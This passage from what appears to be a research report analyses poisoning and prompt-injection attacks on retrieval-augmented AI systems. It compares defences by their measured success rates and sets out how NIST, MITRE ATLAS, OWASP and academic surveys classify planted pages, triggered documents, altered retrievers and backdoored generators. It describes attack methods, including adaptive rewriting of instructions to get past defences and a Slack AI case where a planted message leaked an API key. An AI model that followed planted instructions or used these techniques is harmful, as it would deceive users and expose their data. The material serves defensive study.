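Filters that look for strange text also struggle with fluent falsehoods. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) describes perplexity-based detection, which looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, as ineffective against PoisonedRAG. Phantom's optimised strings can be unreadable, so such a filter would be more likely to catch them. In a 2025 benchmark of 13 attacks, Zhang and colleagues found that detection mostly had a negligible effect and that hybrid defences helped only partly.

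### Keeping instructions apart from data

Another approach is to let the retrieved text through but stop the generator from obeying it. The operator can mark which parts of the input are data, train the generator to ignore commands in those parts, or both. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* notes that markers may not work on a model that hasn't been trained to follow them. The framework ranks text by its source, so that a retrieved document can't override the operator's policy. Together with a filter on the user's input and a check on the output, this lowered attack success from 71.4% to 11.3%, but those figures don't show the effect of the ranking alone.

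*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against both instructions and false passages. SecAlign++ trains the generator to ignore injected commands, and PISanitizer tries to remove them from the text. DataSentinel and PIGuard are detectors, and the system refuses to answer when they flag something. The table gives results on Natural Questions. For "Adapted instruction", a language model kept rewriting the instruction, for instance as an author's note, until the instruction got past the defence or the attempts ran out.

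| Defence | Usefulness without attack | Plain instruction succeeds | Adapted instruction succeeds | False passages succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 49% | 100% | 81% |
| SecAlign++ | 78% | 5% | 8% | 58% |
| PISanitizer | 91% | 10% | 92% | 67% |
| DataSentinel | 80% | 29% | 37% | 44% |
| PIGuard | 91% | 21% | 87% | 81% |

SecAlign++ reduced the success of instructions by about nine-tenths, but that of false passages by just over a quarter. The system also became less useful when it was not under attack, so the smaller reduction may have come from using its documents less rather than from resisting falsehoods better. PIGuard more than halved the success of plain instructions and had no effect on false passages, which fits Rai's result.

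DataSentinel, which was built to find injected prompts, is an exception because it lowered the success rate of false passages from 81% to 44%. False alarms can't easily explain the whole drop, since usefulness without an attack fell by only 11 points. Geng and colleagues call every defence they tested ineffective against false passages, which seems too harsh for DataSentinel, and they don't explain why it flagged so many. The PISanitizer results show that a defence can look strong against a fixed instruction but fail when the attacker adapts.

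### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which is designed to withstand bad passages rather than identify them. In its usual form, the generator answers the question once for each retrieved passage, seeing only that passage, so one bad passage can spoil only one answer. RobustRAG then combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of each.

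One version extracts keywords from the separate answers and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least

μ = min(αn, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For questions with short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. The generator then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

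Suppose the shop's retriever returns ten pages: nine genuine pages that give a two-year warranty and one planted page that gives five years. Then n = 10 and μ = 2. "Five" appears in only one answer, so RobustRAG drops it. If instead only two of the nine genuine pages mention the warranty period, the other seven lead to "I don't know", so n = 3 and μ = 0.6. RobustRAG then keeps both "five" and "two", and the final answer could be either one.

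Xiang and colleagues say that a robust answer is possible only when the honest passages with useful information outnumber the malicious ones, but the example shows that a narrow majority may not be enough. When an attacker fills all five places with planted texts, as Zou and colleagues usually did, no honest passages remain to outvote them.

The other version combines the answers token by token. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the generator assigns when given each passage alone. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. In the simplest setting, if the clean passages put the leading token ahead by more than 1, a single planted passage can't change the choice, whatever it contains.

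This kind of reasoning let Xiang and colleagues prove that some answers were safe from any single bad passage among ten. On two sets of questions with short answers, the proofs covered 26% to 38% of the questions. The tested attacks did much worse than the worst case allowed by the proofs:

| Planted passage, one of ten | Success without RobustRAG | Success with RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 66–100% | 0–15% |
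| False statement | 37–86% | 0–15% |

(The ranges cover two question sets, a biography-writing task and two small language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.)

RobustRAG worked about equally well against both kinds of text because it limits a passage's influence without examining its content. The same reasoning should apply to case B. Xiang and colleagues didn't test Phantom, but their proofs hold whatever the planted passage contains. A command to refuse might achieve even less, since RobustRAG ignores answers of "I don't know".

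RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system, and Xiang and colleagues didn't extend it to questions that require combining facts from several passages. It also protects only the text of the answer. If the generator can send email while reading a single passage, a command planted in that passage could make it send one before RobustRAG combines the answers. RobustRAG would fail completely in case E, because the user's question, including the trigger phrase, accompanies every passage.

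### Tracing a bad answer to its source

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents a method for tracing a bad answer to the text that caused it. The system keeps a log of each question, the passages given to the generator and the answer. When someone flags an answer, the method hides part of the logged text and runs the generator again to see whether the answer changes.

The method first hides the words in a passage that match the bad answer. If that doesn't stop the bad answer, it hides whole passages one at a time, then sentences within the most influential passage, then shorter phrases. In one example, a system names Sydney as the capital of Australia. One passage correctly names Canberra and another falsely names Sydney. Hiding the false sentence stops the wrong answer, and the method then finds the few words in that sentence that caused it.

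Cui and Liu tested the method on five attacks and six language models. They compared the characters it marked with those the attacker had planted, using an F1 score in which 1 is a perfect match. Average scores for the five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO. Older methods, which mark whole passages, scored at most 0.14 on Natural Questions. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since marking a whole passage always includes too much. Three of the older methods, which Cui and Liu adapted to mark shorter spans, scored between 0.31 and 0.82 on the four open models.

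Tracing should work on instructions as well as false statements because it measures what happens when the text is missing. However, the experiments counted only answers that matched a planted claim, so they provide little evidence about commands. Cui and Liu also didn't test Phantom or AgentPoison. By default, the method investigates only answers whose wording overlaps with a retrieved passage, so it could miss a command to refuse unless the operator changes that setting.

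The main weakness is that someone has to notice the bad answer first. A customer who believes an answer promising a five-year warranty has no reason to report it. Cui and Liu also exclude attacks that alter the retriever or the generator. In case D, tracing would probably find the planted page but not the altered retriever that keeps returning such pages. In case E, the assistant would keep misbehaving even with every passage hidden, which would at least suggest that the fault is in the generator.

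### Inspecting and retraining weights

Khilar's comparison of weights can detect an altered model, unless the attacker trained the model to evade the method, but it can't detect a planted page. Retraining also doesn't reliably fix case E.

Retraining can, however, help against attacks that never changed the weights. SecAlign++ changes the generator's weights to stop planted instructions, as in case C. The place where a defence acts therefore doesn't show what the attacker altered, so a shop that solves its problem by retraining the generator can't conclude that it had a backdoor.

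### The defences set against the five cases

In the table, "tested" marks a cell based on an experiment with that kind of attack, and "reasoned" marks an inference from how the defence works.

| Defence | A: false page | B: triggered page | C: page with a command | D: altered retriever and page | E: altered generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting instructions (nokast-secureRAG) | Almost no help (tested) | May help if the page contains a command (reasoned) | Helps (tested) | May help if the page contains a command (reasoned) | No help (reasoned) |
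| Separating instructions from data (SecAlign++) | Helps a little (tested) | May help if the page contains a command (reasoned) | Helps (tested) | May help if the page contains a command (reasoned) | No help (reasoned) |
| Answering separately (RobustRAG) | Helps if planted passages are few (tested) | Helps if planted passages are few (reasoned) | Helps if planted passages are few (tested) | Helps if planted passages are few (reasoned) | No help (reasoned) |
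| Tracing (Needle-in-RAG) | Finds the text afterwards (tested) | Probably finds the text (reasoned) | Probably finds the text (reasoned) | Finds the page but not the altered retriever (reasoned) | Points to the generator at best (reasoned) |
| Inspecting weights (Khilar's method) | No help (reasoned) | No help (reasoned) | No help (reasoned) | May find the altered retriever (reasoned) | Sometimes finds the trigger (tested) |
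| Limiting who can write to the corpus | Helps (reasoned) | Helps (reasoned) | Helps (reasoned) | Keeps the page out, but the retriever stays altered (reasoned) | No help (reasoned) |

Only 8 of the 30 cells are based on experiments, and none of those are in the columns for cases B and D. The table is therefore much better evidence about the difference between false statements and instructions than about triggers.

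The results in the tested cells also call for some caution. Dahal and Xiong compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence, and found that defences can prevent some attacks but also introduce the attacker's answer where it hadn't appeared before. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 questions, and a defence prevents 30 of those successes but causes 5 new ones, the success rate falls to 35%, which doesn't show the 5 new errors. They also found that the ranking of defences can depend on how attack success is judged.

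### Controlling who can write to the corpus

The strongest evidence for treating the attacks as one category comes from a defence that ignores what a page says. Cases A, B and C all require the attacker to get a page into the corpus. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption for all 13 attacks in their benchmark, which include false statements, injected instructions and triggered documents. Adding this step to the earlier formula gives

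P(success) = P(the page enters the corpus) × P(the generator receives it, if it enters) × P(chosen answer, if received)

Limiting who can write to the corpus lowers the chance that a page gets in, and it does so by the same proportion for every kind of page. Suppose a false page would succeed on 60% of its target questions once in the corpus, and a page with a command would succeed on 40%. If the shop's checks stop nine out of ten planted pages, the average success rates fall to 6% and 4%. But if an attacker submits ten pages, each with an independent 10% chance of getting in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the shop would also need to limit repeated submissions.

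The layered framework uses provenance, the record of where a page came from, to decide which text the assistant may treat as instructions, but this doesn't protect against a false warranty period. The shop could also use provenance to decide which pages the assistant should trust on a given subject. If the assistant accepted warranty terms only from the shop's own policy pages, a false period in a customer review would have no effect, and neither would a claim in the review that the policy pages were out of date.

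These measures have drawbacks and gaps. A shop that excludes customer reviews loses whatever its customers know about the products. A seller with permission to edit a product page can still plant a command in it, and so can anyone who steals the seller's password. An assistant that reads incoming email or live web pages has no fixed corpus to protect. None of the experiments above measured how much write limits help, so the argument for them rests on reasoning alone.

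### How far this supports a single category

Whoever decides what goes into the corpus can reasonably treat these attacks as one category, because the same checks apply whether a page contains a lie, a command or an optimised string. RobustRAG's results suggest that some defences inside the system can also work without distinguishing between them.

Attackers can also switch from commands to false claims. Geng and colleagues point out that when the attacker's goal resembles the user's task, an injection needs no instruction and becomes disinformation. In case C, the attacker could replace the command to recommend a site with a false claim that the site is the shop's official partner. A generator trained to ignore commands might still recommend the site. Geng and colleagues also cite OpenAI's observation that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering,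 in which the attacker persuades the victim instead of exploiting a technical flaw. A shop that defends only against commands may therefore face more false claims.

But a single category is a poor guide to choosing a detector or a better generator. nokast-secureRAG flagged 99.4% of texts containing instructions and 0.7% of the other kind, and SecAlign++ also worked far better against instructions. A team that tested either defence on instructions and recorded the result as protection against corpus poisoning would greatly overestimate its protection in case A.

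The trigger seems to matter less for choosing a defence than for testing one. If the page in case B contains a command, the shop can try defences against commands, and if the page contains a false statement, the shop needs defences against falsehoods. But a tester who never mentions Norvik won't retrieve the page and can't tell whether the defence works. Experiments on triggered documents could still change this view, especially if the optimised strings that get such pages retrieved also interfere with the detectors.

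## How NIST, MITRE and OWASP classify attacks on a corpus

A team defending a retrieval system often starts from a published list of attacks. If the list classifies a false warranty page as prompt injection, the team may buy a detector for instructions, which will probably miss the page. Three well-known lists come from NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency), MITRE (an American non-profit that does research for the government) and OWASP (a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security). All three cover models with poisoned weights, but they treat planted pages differently.

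### Four kinds of control in NIST's scheme

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's classification, which is voluntary guidance. It sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker controls, and Section 3.1.3 describes four kinds of control.

| Capability | What the attacker controls | Attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|
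| Training data control | Some of the data a model learns from | Data poisoning |
| Model control | The model's parameters | Model poisoning, removal of safety training |
| Resource control | Documents or web pages that the model takes in at run time | Indirect prompt injection |
| Query access | The attacker's own queries | Prompt injection by the user, theft of prompts or models |

An attacker with resource control can change the corpus K, while one who controls the training data or the model can change the generator G or the retriever R.

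The glossary defines poisoning attacks as attacks that interfere with a model during its training stage. Data poisoning is a poisoning attack "in which an adversary controls part of the training data". A backdoor poisoning attack is a poisoning attack that makes a model behave as the attacker chose when the input follows a certain pattern. Because Vassilev and colleagues define a backdoor as something introduced during training, the page in case B does not count as one.

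They also separate backdoors from targeted poisoning, which changes a model's behaviour on particular queries. But their example of targeted poisoning, a model that summarises text wrongly when the query contains a trigger word, also fits their definition of a backdoor. An attack like case E could therefore get either label.

### A prompt injection without a prompt

Vassilev and colleagues put planted documents under indirect prompt injection, which they define as prompt injection carried out through resource control. Section 3.4.2 lists five techniques for making a system produce the output an attacker wants. One is "knowledge base poisoning", where the knowledge base is the corpus, and the two examples are PoisonedRAG and Phantom. Their glossary limits poisoning to attacks that interfere with training, so planting a document in a corpus doesn't fit the definition.

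Phantom fits reasonably well under prompt injection, since its passage ends with a command. PoisonedRAG is much harder to place there. Vassilev and colleagues explain indirect prompt injection as a way to "inject system prompts" from a distance, where a system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to the model. PoisonedRAG's passages, such as a made-up story in which Tim Cook goes to run OpenAI, contain no instructions.

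The glossary defines prompt injection more broadly than that explanation does, as any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by someone more trusted, such as the application's designer. PoisonedRAG fits this definition because the false passage ends up in the same input as the operator's instructions. So does every other deliberate falsehood that reaches the generator through the corpus. On this reading, a text counts as prompt injection because of how it reached the prompt, whether or not it gives an instruction.

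Vassilev and colleagues also compare the underlying flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. That comparison supports a narrower definition. If a customer types a false address into a form, the database stores it, but that isn't SQL injection. The false warranty page is like the false address, while Case C is like the text that the database runs as a command.

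NIST's classification of an attack also determines which advice appears alongside it. For indirect prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest training models to give some sources more authority than others, filtering instructions out of third-party text, marking untrusted text, and telling the model to disregard any instructions in it. These measures make sense in case C but do little against the false statement in case A. Vassilev and colleagues also advise designers to assume that some injections will succeed, but their examples concern what a model is permitted to do, not whether its answers are true.

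Phantom is also hard to classify by goal because its commands have different effects. A command to refuse stops customers from getting answers about the brand. That sounds like a loss of availability, which Vassilev and colleagues define as a disruption of other users' access to a system's outputs. A command to print the retrieved emails violates privacy. Their report lists Phantom only under integrity, though it mentions that the attack can serve several objectives.

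If a team recorded incidents by NIST's code numbers, its records would also not show that a corpus had been poisoned, because the index has no number for knowledge base poisoning. The nearest entries are indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and "misaligned outputs" (NISTAML.027), the number attached to the section that mentions PoisonedRAG.

### RAG Poisoning in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It distinguishes between techniques, which are what an attacker does, and tactics, which are what those actions are for at that point in the attack. The table lists the techniques closest to corpus poisoning, with their tactics in the July 2026 version.

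| Technique | What the attacker does | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval Content Crafting | Writes text that users' queries will retrieve | Resource Development |
| RAG Poisoning | Gets content into the data that a retrieval system indexes | Persistence |
| False RAG Entry Injection | Puts a fake document inside an ordinary one | Defense Evasion |
| Indirect prompt injection | Gets a prompt to the model through a separate data source | Execution |
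| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Manipulates an agent's memory or conversation thread | Persistence |
| Training Data Poisoning | Tampers with data used for training or fine-tuning | Persistence |

MITRE lists RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) as a separate technique from prompt injection and training data poisoning. Under its definition, the planted content can be false or misleading information, a prompt injection with malicious instructions, or a false RAG entry. PoisonedRAG therefore fits the definition even though its passages are not prompts.

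Persistence means keeping a foothold in the system through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. A planted page keeps that foothold for as long as it stays in the corpus. MITRE also lists Training Data Poisoning under Persistence, but says that behaviour learned from poisoned data may remain after the data are no longer accessible. The shop therefore needs the name of the technique, not just the tactic, to know whether to delete a document or replace a model.

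MITRE assigns indirect prompt injection to Execution, a tactic it describes as running malicious code. In case C, the shop's generator doesn't run the page as code, but it does treat the attacker's sentence as an instruction. Case A has no such step because the generator uses the false page only as evidence.

False RAG Entry Injection places a fake document inside a real one. For example, a customer review might contain a passage laid out like a separate policy page, with an invented title, author and date. The shop's database holds one review, but the generator may read the retrieved text as a review followed by an official policy. MITRE points out that this gets past tools that monitor the data, and that nobody can delete the fake document directly because it isn't a separate entry. It would also weaken the defence of trusting only policy pages about the warranty, unless the software checked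 each page's origin in the database instead of relying on the title, author and date given in the text.

MITRE's companion catalogue, D3FEND, matches attacks with defences through artifacts (files, records and other digital objects). Its page *RAG Poisoning* repeats the definition but lists no artifacts, so D3FEND doesn't yet link the technique to any defences.

### One attack, several labels

MITRE expects a single attack to involve several techniques, as in its case study of Slack AI, an assistant that searches messages in the workplace chat program Slack. A researcher wanted an API key (a secret code that gives software access to a service) that the victim had stored in a private channel. The table lists six of the eight steps in the case study.

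| What happened | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher wrote a phrase that a question about the key would match | Retrieval Content Crafting | Resource Development |
| The researcher wrote an instruction | LLM Prompt Crafting | Resource Development |
| The researcher posted both in a public channel, which Slack AI indexed | RAG Poisoning | Persistence |
| The victim asked for the key, and Slack AI retrieved the message and followed the instruction | Indirect prompt injection | Execution |
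| Slack AI retrieved the key from the private channel | RAG Credential Harvesting | Credential Access |
| The reply showed a link that would send the key to the attacker's server | LLM Response Rendering | Exfiltration |

The phrase and the instruction serve the same purposes as the first and last parts of a Phantom passage. MITRE records them separately, which shows where a defence would act. A better detector might catch the instruction, but keeping public messages out of searches for private information would stop the attack whatever the message contained.

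An instruction can also be used to plant false information. In another of MITRE's case studies, a researcher hid a prompt in a shared Google document. When a user referred to the document in a conversation with ChatGPT, the prompt made it store a list of incorrect facts in its memory, where they could mislead the user in later conversations. MITRE labels the first stage indirect prompt injection and the second AI Agent Context Poisoning. A defence against commands would have kept the facts from being stored, but it would not have detected them afterwards because they contained no commands.

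### Triggers and unchanged weights in ATLAS

MITRE uses the word "backdoor" for Training Data Poisoning and for changes to a model's architecture, but not in its definition of RAG Poisoning. Poisoned training data can embed backdoors that specific inputs activate. If an attacker adds a second network that changes the model's behaviour on certain inputs, MITRE calls that effectively a backdoor.

MITRE's ATLAS uses "triggered" in a different sense, for a prompt injection that a user's action or an event sets off, often by activating an agent. An incoming email could be such an event. Case B fits this wording because the customer performs an action by typing "Norvik", but MITRE lists this kind of injection only for agents, and the shop's assistant only answers questions. NIST uses "execution triggers" in yet another sense, for optimised strings in the planted text that make a model carry out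 an injected command. Phantom's middle part, s_gen, would be an execution trigger, but the brand name would not.

A recent addition, dated 31 July 2026, is a technique called Modify Prompt Construction Logic. A downloaded model often comes with a template that arranges the operator's instructions, the conversation and the user's question into the text the model reads. An attacker can alter this template without changing the model's weights. The altered template may then add hidden instructions to later requests.

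Suppose the shop downloads such a file, and its template adds a command to refuse whenever the question contains "Norvik". The system then has a backdoor under the behavioural definition but not under the training-based one. The shop has to replace the template or the whole file, because deleting documents or inspecting the weights won't help.

MITRE groups this technique with poisoned weights and altered architectures under Manipulate AI Model. The general description covers files that behave as expected except on selected inputs, where they behave maliciously. In all of these attacks, the attacker tampered with the model's file or something bundled with it, which is a sensible way to group attacks for repair. This classification puts the altered template with case E and leaves case B with the documents.

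### OWASP's list of ten risks

OWASP ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. Its categories are broad enough that several can apply to one attack. The table takes its ranks from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a comparison of the list's two latest editions by the security company Citadelo. The last column is based only on the categories' names.

| Category | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Cases that the name could cover |
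|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | C, and B or D if the page contains a command |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | D and E, if the shop downloaded the altered model |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | D and E, and also A, B and C if the corpus counts as data |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | A |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | A to D, since all of them depend on retrieval by vectors |

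The 2025 edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10 spread attacks on a corpus over at least three categories: prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses. The 2026 edition keeps all three. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an overview from the security company Invicti, reports that the scope of vector and embedding weaknesses hasn't changed. The most visible change of scope is that a neighbouring category, "system prompt leakage", has become "hidden context exposure" and now covers any hidden operational context.

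The larger change is in how OWASP ranks the risks. Earlier editions relied on a community vote, but the 2026 edition gives records of real incidents 25% of the weight. According to Citadelo, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify.

Attacks on a corpus could be common despite the ninth-place ranking, because they can be classified under several categories. Suppose 60 of 1,000 classified incidents involve planted documents, with 40 classified under prompt injection, 12 under data and model poisoning and 8 under vector and embedding weaknesses. The last category would look minor even though planted documents featured in 6% of all incidents. Vulnerability databases also mostly record software flaws, so a false warranty page in one shop's corpus might never appear in them because there is no faulty program to report.

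Invicti notes that misinformation ranked far higher in the incident records than in the community's vote. This is only weak evidence that attackers are planting more false pages, because a system can give false answers without anyone attacking it.

OWASP (2026) announced the new edition on 1 September. In the announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that sponsors the project, noted that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. He advises companies to limit what a fooled agent can reach before it acts. Zenity has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice is good for case C, where a planted command does far more damage if the assistant can send emails. It does little for a customer who reads a false warranty period and believes it. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* also links the update to the growing use of agents and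 retrieval.

### The five cases under each scheme

The table classifies the shop's five attacks under the three schemes. The NIST and MITRE columns use the definitions above, and the OWASP column again uses category names.

| Case | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: false page | Indirect prompt injection, as knowledge base poisoning | RAG Poisoning | Data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, or misinformation |
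| B: triggered page | Indirect prompt injection, as knowledge base poisoning | RAG Poisoning, plus indirect prompt injection if the page contains a command | Vector and embedding weaknesses or data and model poisoning, plus prompt injection if the page contains a command |
| C: page with a command | Indirect prompt injection | RAG Poisoning and indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection, possibly also vector and embedding weaknesses |
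| D: altered retriever and page | Model poisoning for the retriever, indirect prompt injection for the page | Poison AI Model and RAG Poisoning | Data and model poisoning, supply chain, or vector and embedding weaknesses |
| E: altered generator | Backdoor poisoning, through the training data or the model | Training Data Poisoning or Poison AI Model | Data and model poisoning, or supply chain |

ATLAS is the most useful of the three for separating cases A and C. It classifies both as RAG Poisoning, but only case C also gets the label for indirect prompt injection. A team that applies both labels consistently can later count how many planted pages contained commands. NIST's scheme classifies both cases as indirect prompt injection, so the difference is lost unless someone records it separately.

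In case B, the trigger has no category of its own. NIST uses "backdoor" only for attacks on training, and MITRE uses the label RAG Poisoning whether the page comes up for one question or for every question that names a brand. MITRE's definition mentions content that always surfaces for a specific query, but that fits PoisonedRAG's attacks on single questions better than a brand name that can appear in thousands of different questions. A tester who read only these labels in an incident report wouldn't know to include "Norvik" in the test questions.

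Case D needs two labels in both NIST's scheme and ATLAS because the attacker altered two things. If someone reports only RAG Poisoning, the shop will delete the page but keep the altered retriever. NIST's terms make this mistake slightly more likely. Vassilev and colleagues describe a retrieval-augmented system as a model paired with a separate retrieval system, so a reader could easily take "model" to mean only the generator and never ask whether anyone had poisoned the retriever.

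AgentPoison shows that an attack can also seem to fit two ATLAS techniques when it changes only one thing. The attacker adds pairs of queries and solutions to a store that an agent searches, so RAG Poisoning is the better match. The agent's designers call the store a memory, which makes the attack sound like AI Agent Context Poisoning, but MITRE describes that technique as prompting a model to change its own memory or leaving instructions in a conversation.

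A false statement can also fall outside the main ATLAS techniques. Suppose the shop's assistant reads live web pages, and one of them gives a false warranty period. RAG Poisoning requires data that a retrieval system has indexed, and this page was never in the shop's corpus. MITRE's entry for harmful websites, Drive-by Compromise, covers pages that carry prompt injections or malicious code, and this page has neither. NIST's resource control does cover the page, since it includes any web page that a model reads at run time, but NIST's label for this is again indirect prompt injection.

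## Why research surveys put the same attack in different places

NIST, MITRE and OWASP disagree about how to classify a planted page, and researchers who survey the field disagree even more. Two surveys from 2025 describe PoisonedRAG in much the same way, but one classifies it as an attack on a finished model and the other as an attack on training, because they use different criteria to sort attacks. Another survey, from 2026, puts AgentPoison in two categories.

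### Three attacks in four surveys

PoisonedRAG adds false texts to a corpus. AgentPoison adds triggered examples to an agent's memory. TrojanRAG both retrains the retriever and adds texts to the corpus.

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the phase the attacker exploits: pre-training, fine-tuning or inference (use of the finished model). *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) uses the phases training, inference and service deployment. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers only attacks on training and fine-tuning, and identifies 65 relevant papers. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats to agents by source: a flaw in the agent (endogenous), an outside attacker (exogenous),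 or the agent's interaction with its surroundings and with other agents.

| Survey | PoisonedRAG | AgentPoison | TrojanRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | "Inference Phase Attacks", under "Knowledge Poisoning" | Same place | Same place |
| Xu and Parhi | "Training-Phase Attacks", under "Input-based Attacks" | Not in their table of backdoor and poisoning attacks | Not in that table |
| Fendley and colleagues | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
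| Xu and colleagues | Not in their table of attacks, but cited as an example of two underlying weaknesses | "Backdoor & poisoning attack" (exogenous) and "Limitations of knowledge application" (endogenous) | Not in their table of attacks |

All three attacks are hard to fit into the survey by Zhou and colleagues, who describe backdoors on language models as generally "training-time white-box integrity attacks". White-box means the attacker can see inside the model. They say the attacker first trains the model on poisoned data and later activates the backdoor with a trigger. PoisonedRAG involves neither that training nor a trigger.

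They explain that attackers in the inference phase can't change the model's parameters, so they manipulate prompts or contaminate outside resources such as the retrieval database. That is true of PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison, but TrojanRAG's attacker changes the retriever's parameters, so putting TrojanRAG in this category makes sense only if "the model" means the generator. The same category contains TFLexAttack, which tampers with a language model's embedding dictionary and its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. As they describe it, that attack doesn't involve a corpus.

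Xu and Parhi define input-based attacks as ones that plant a backdoor by modifying the training dataset, which they say requires full access to that dataset. PoisonedRAG's attacker needs no access to the training dataset. Xu and Parhi's diagram of PoisonedRAG shows the retriever fetching the planted text at inference time, and TrustRAG, the defence they describe for it, filters the retrieval database instead of the training data.

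Judging by the rest of their table, Xu and Parhi seem to have first classified attacks like PoisonedRAG as backdoors or poisoning, and then assigned the phase on that basis. They treat backdoors as a special type of data poisoning and put both in the training phase. This includes BadChain and ICLAttack, even though they work through examples in the prompt and change no weights. One training-phase subcategory is even labeled "Inference-based" in the text, although it is "Reasoning-based" in the table.

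### Why AgentPoison appears twice

Xu and colleagues list AgentPoison as exogenous because an outside attacker plants the records. They also mention it among the agent's own flaws, because the agent relies on knowledge that it can't check. Both descriptions are correct, because the attack needs both an attacker and a weakness to exploit. Most attacks will fit both categories when sorted by source, because few succeed against a system without flaws.

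They deal with part of this problem by adding a second classification, which lists six underlying weaknesses in the design of agents. Three of them matter here:

- "Instruction boundary collapse" is the failure to keep commands apart from data. They give it as the main cause of indirect prompt injection.
- "State persistence and integrity hazards" arise when an agent stores data without recording where it came from or being able to revoke it. They give this as the main cause of backdoor and poisoning attacks.
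- "Untrusted observations and feedback integrity" means that the agent doesn't check whether what it reads is authentic or reliable. This makes both kinds of attack worse.

PoisonedRAG illustrates the second and third of these weaknesses but not the first. In discussing it, Xu and colleagues distinguish prompt manipulation from "evidence manipulation", in which the attacker distorts what an agent believes without giving it any instructions. The shop's cases C and A differ in the same way. Knowing which weakness an attack exploits gives a team a better idea of what to fix than knowing only the phase.

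However, the attack categories don't consistently match the weaknesses. Xu and colleagues put the AI2 framework under prompt injection. Its planted prompts combine a string that tricks the retrieval system with instructions that hijack the agent. Phantom's passages have much the same design, but Phantom calls its attack backdoor poisoning. An attack with this design could go in either category, depending on what its designers called it.

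### Four questions, four ways of sorting

Most of the disagreement comes from four questions that surveys might use to classify an attack. The table gives the answers for the three attacks and for case E, the shop's tampered generator.

| Question | PoisonedRAG | AgentPoison | TrojanRAG | Case E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which data does the attacker control? | Texts in the corpus | Records in the agent's memory, and the trigger in the query | The retriever's training data and texts in the corpus | The generator's training data |
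| Which component does the attacker alter? | Corpus | Corpus (the agent's memory) | Retriever and corpus | Generator |
| When does the harm appear? | When someone asks the chosen question | When a query contains the trigger | When a query contains the trigger | When a query contains the trigger |
| What does the attacker want? | A chosen wrong answer | A chosen action | A chosen answer | A chosen output |

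Xu and Parhi's placement makes the most sense as an answer to the question about data. If the corpus counts as data, then planting a text in it is data poisoning, and their scheme puts all data poisoning under training. That last step is mistaken because a system can use data without training on it.

Fendley and colleagues choose which attacks to survey by the component attacked. They include methods that change a language model's weights and exclude attacks on finished models or on systems built around a model. This rules out PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison. TrojanRAG is less clear because it trains a retriever, and many retrievers are versions of BERT, which is one of the survey's search terms. They don't mention TrojanRAG, so either they missed it in their search or they considered it an attack on a system.

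The search terms alone wouldn't have excluded the other two. A title or abstract had to contain a word for poisoning, a word for language models and a word such as "train" or "fine-tuning". An abstract saying that an attack needs no training would pass that test. The filtering therefore depends mostly on the exclusion rules. The reviewers' form for recording each paper's details has a "RAG" option, so they apparently expected some poisoning papers to involve retrieval.

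Zhou and colleagues mostly assign attacks to phases by when the attacker acts, though the phases sound as if they describe when the harm appears. As the table shows, the harm appears at nearly the same stage for every attack. Even a backdoor from pre-training does its harm at inference. Zhou and colleagues also make exceptions. They list an attack on in-context learning under inference, although by their own description its backdoor enters through fine-tuning on poisoned data.

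A survey that sorts attacks by the attacker's goal would group PoisonedRAG with TrojanRAG, because both aim to produce an answer the attacker chose. It would also group them with attacks that train the generator to give that answer. This grouping is useful for estimating harm but not for finding what to repair.

None of the four surveys gives retrieval its own stage. A survey that did could separate attacks on the corpus, the retriever and the generator. PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison would then share a category, case E would have another, and TrojanRAG would need two entries. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark comes close, since it includes attacks on the corpus and excludes attacks that alter the retriever. But it covers only one stage, so it doesn't show how the other stages would fit with it.

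### A timeline for the shop

Sorting attacks by phase works well for ordinary backdoors. The attacker acts during training, the change stays in the weights, and the harm appears when someone uses the model. Everyone can agree to name the attack after the phase when the attacker acted.

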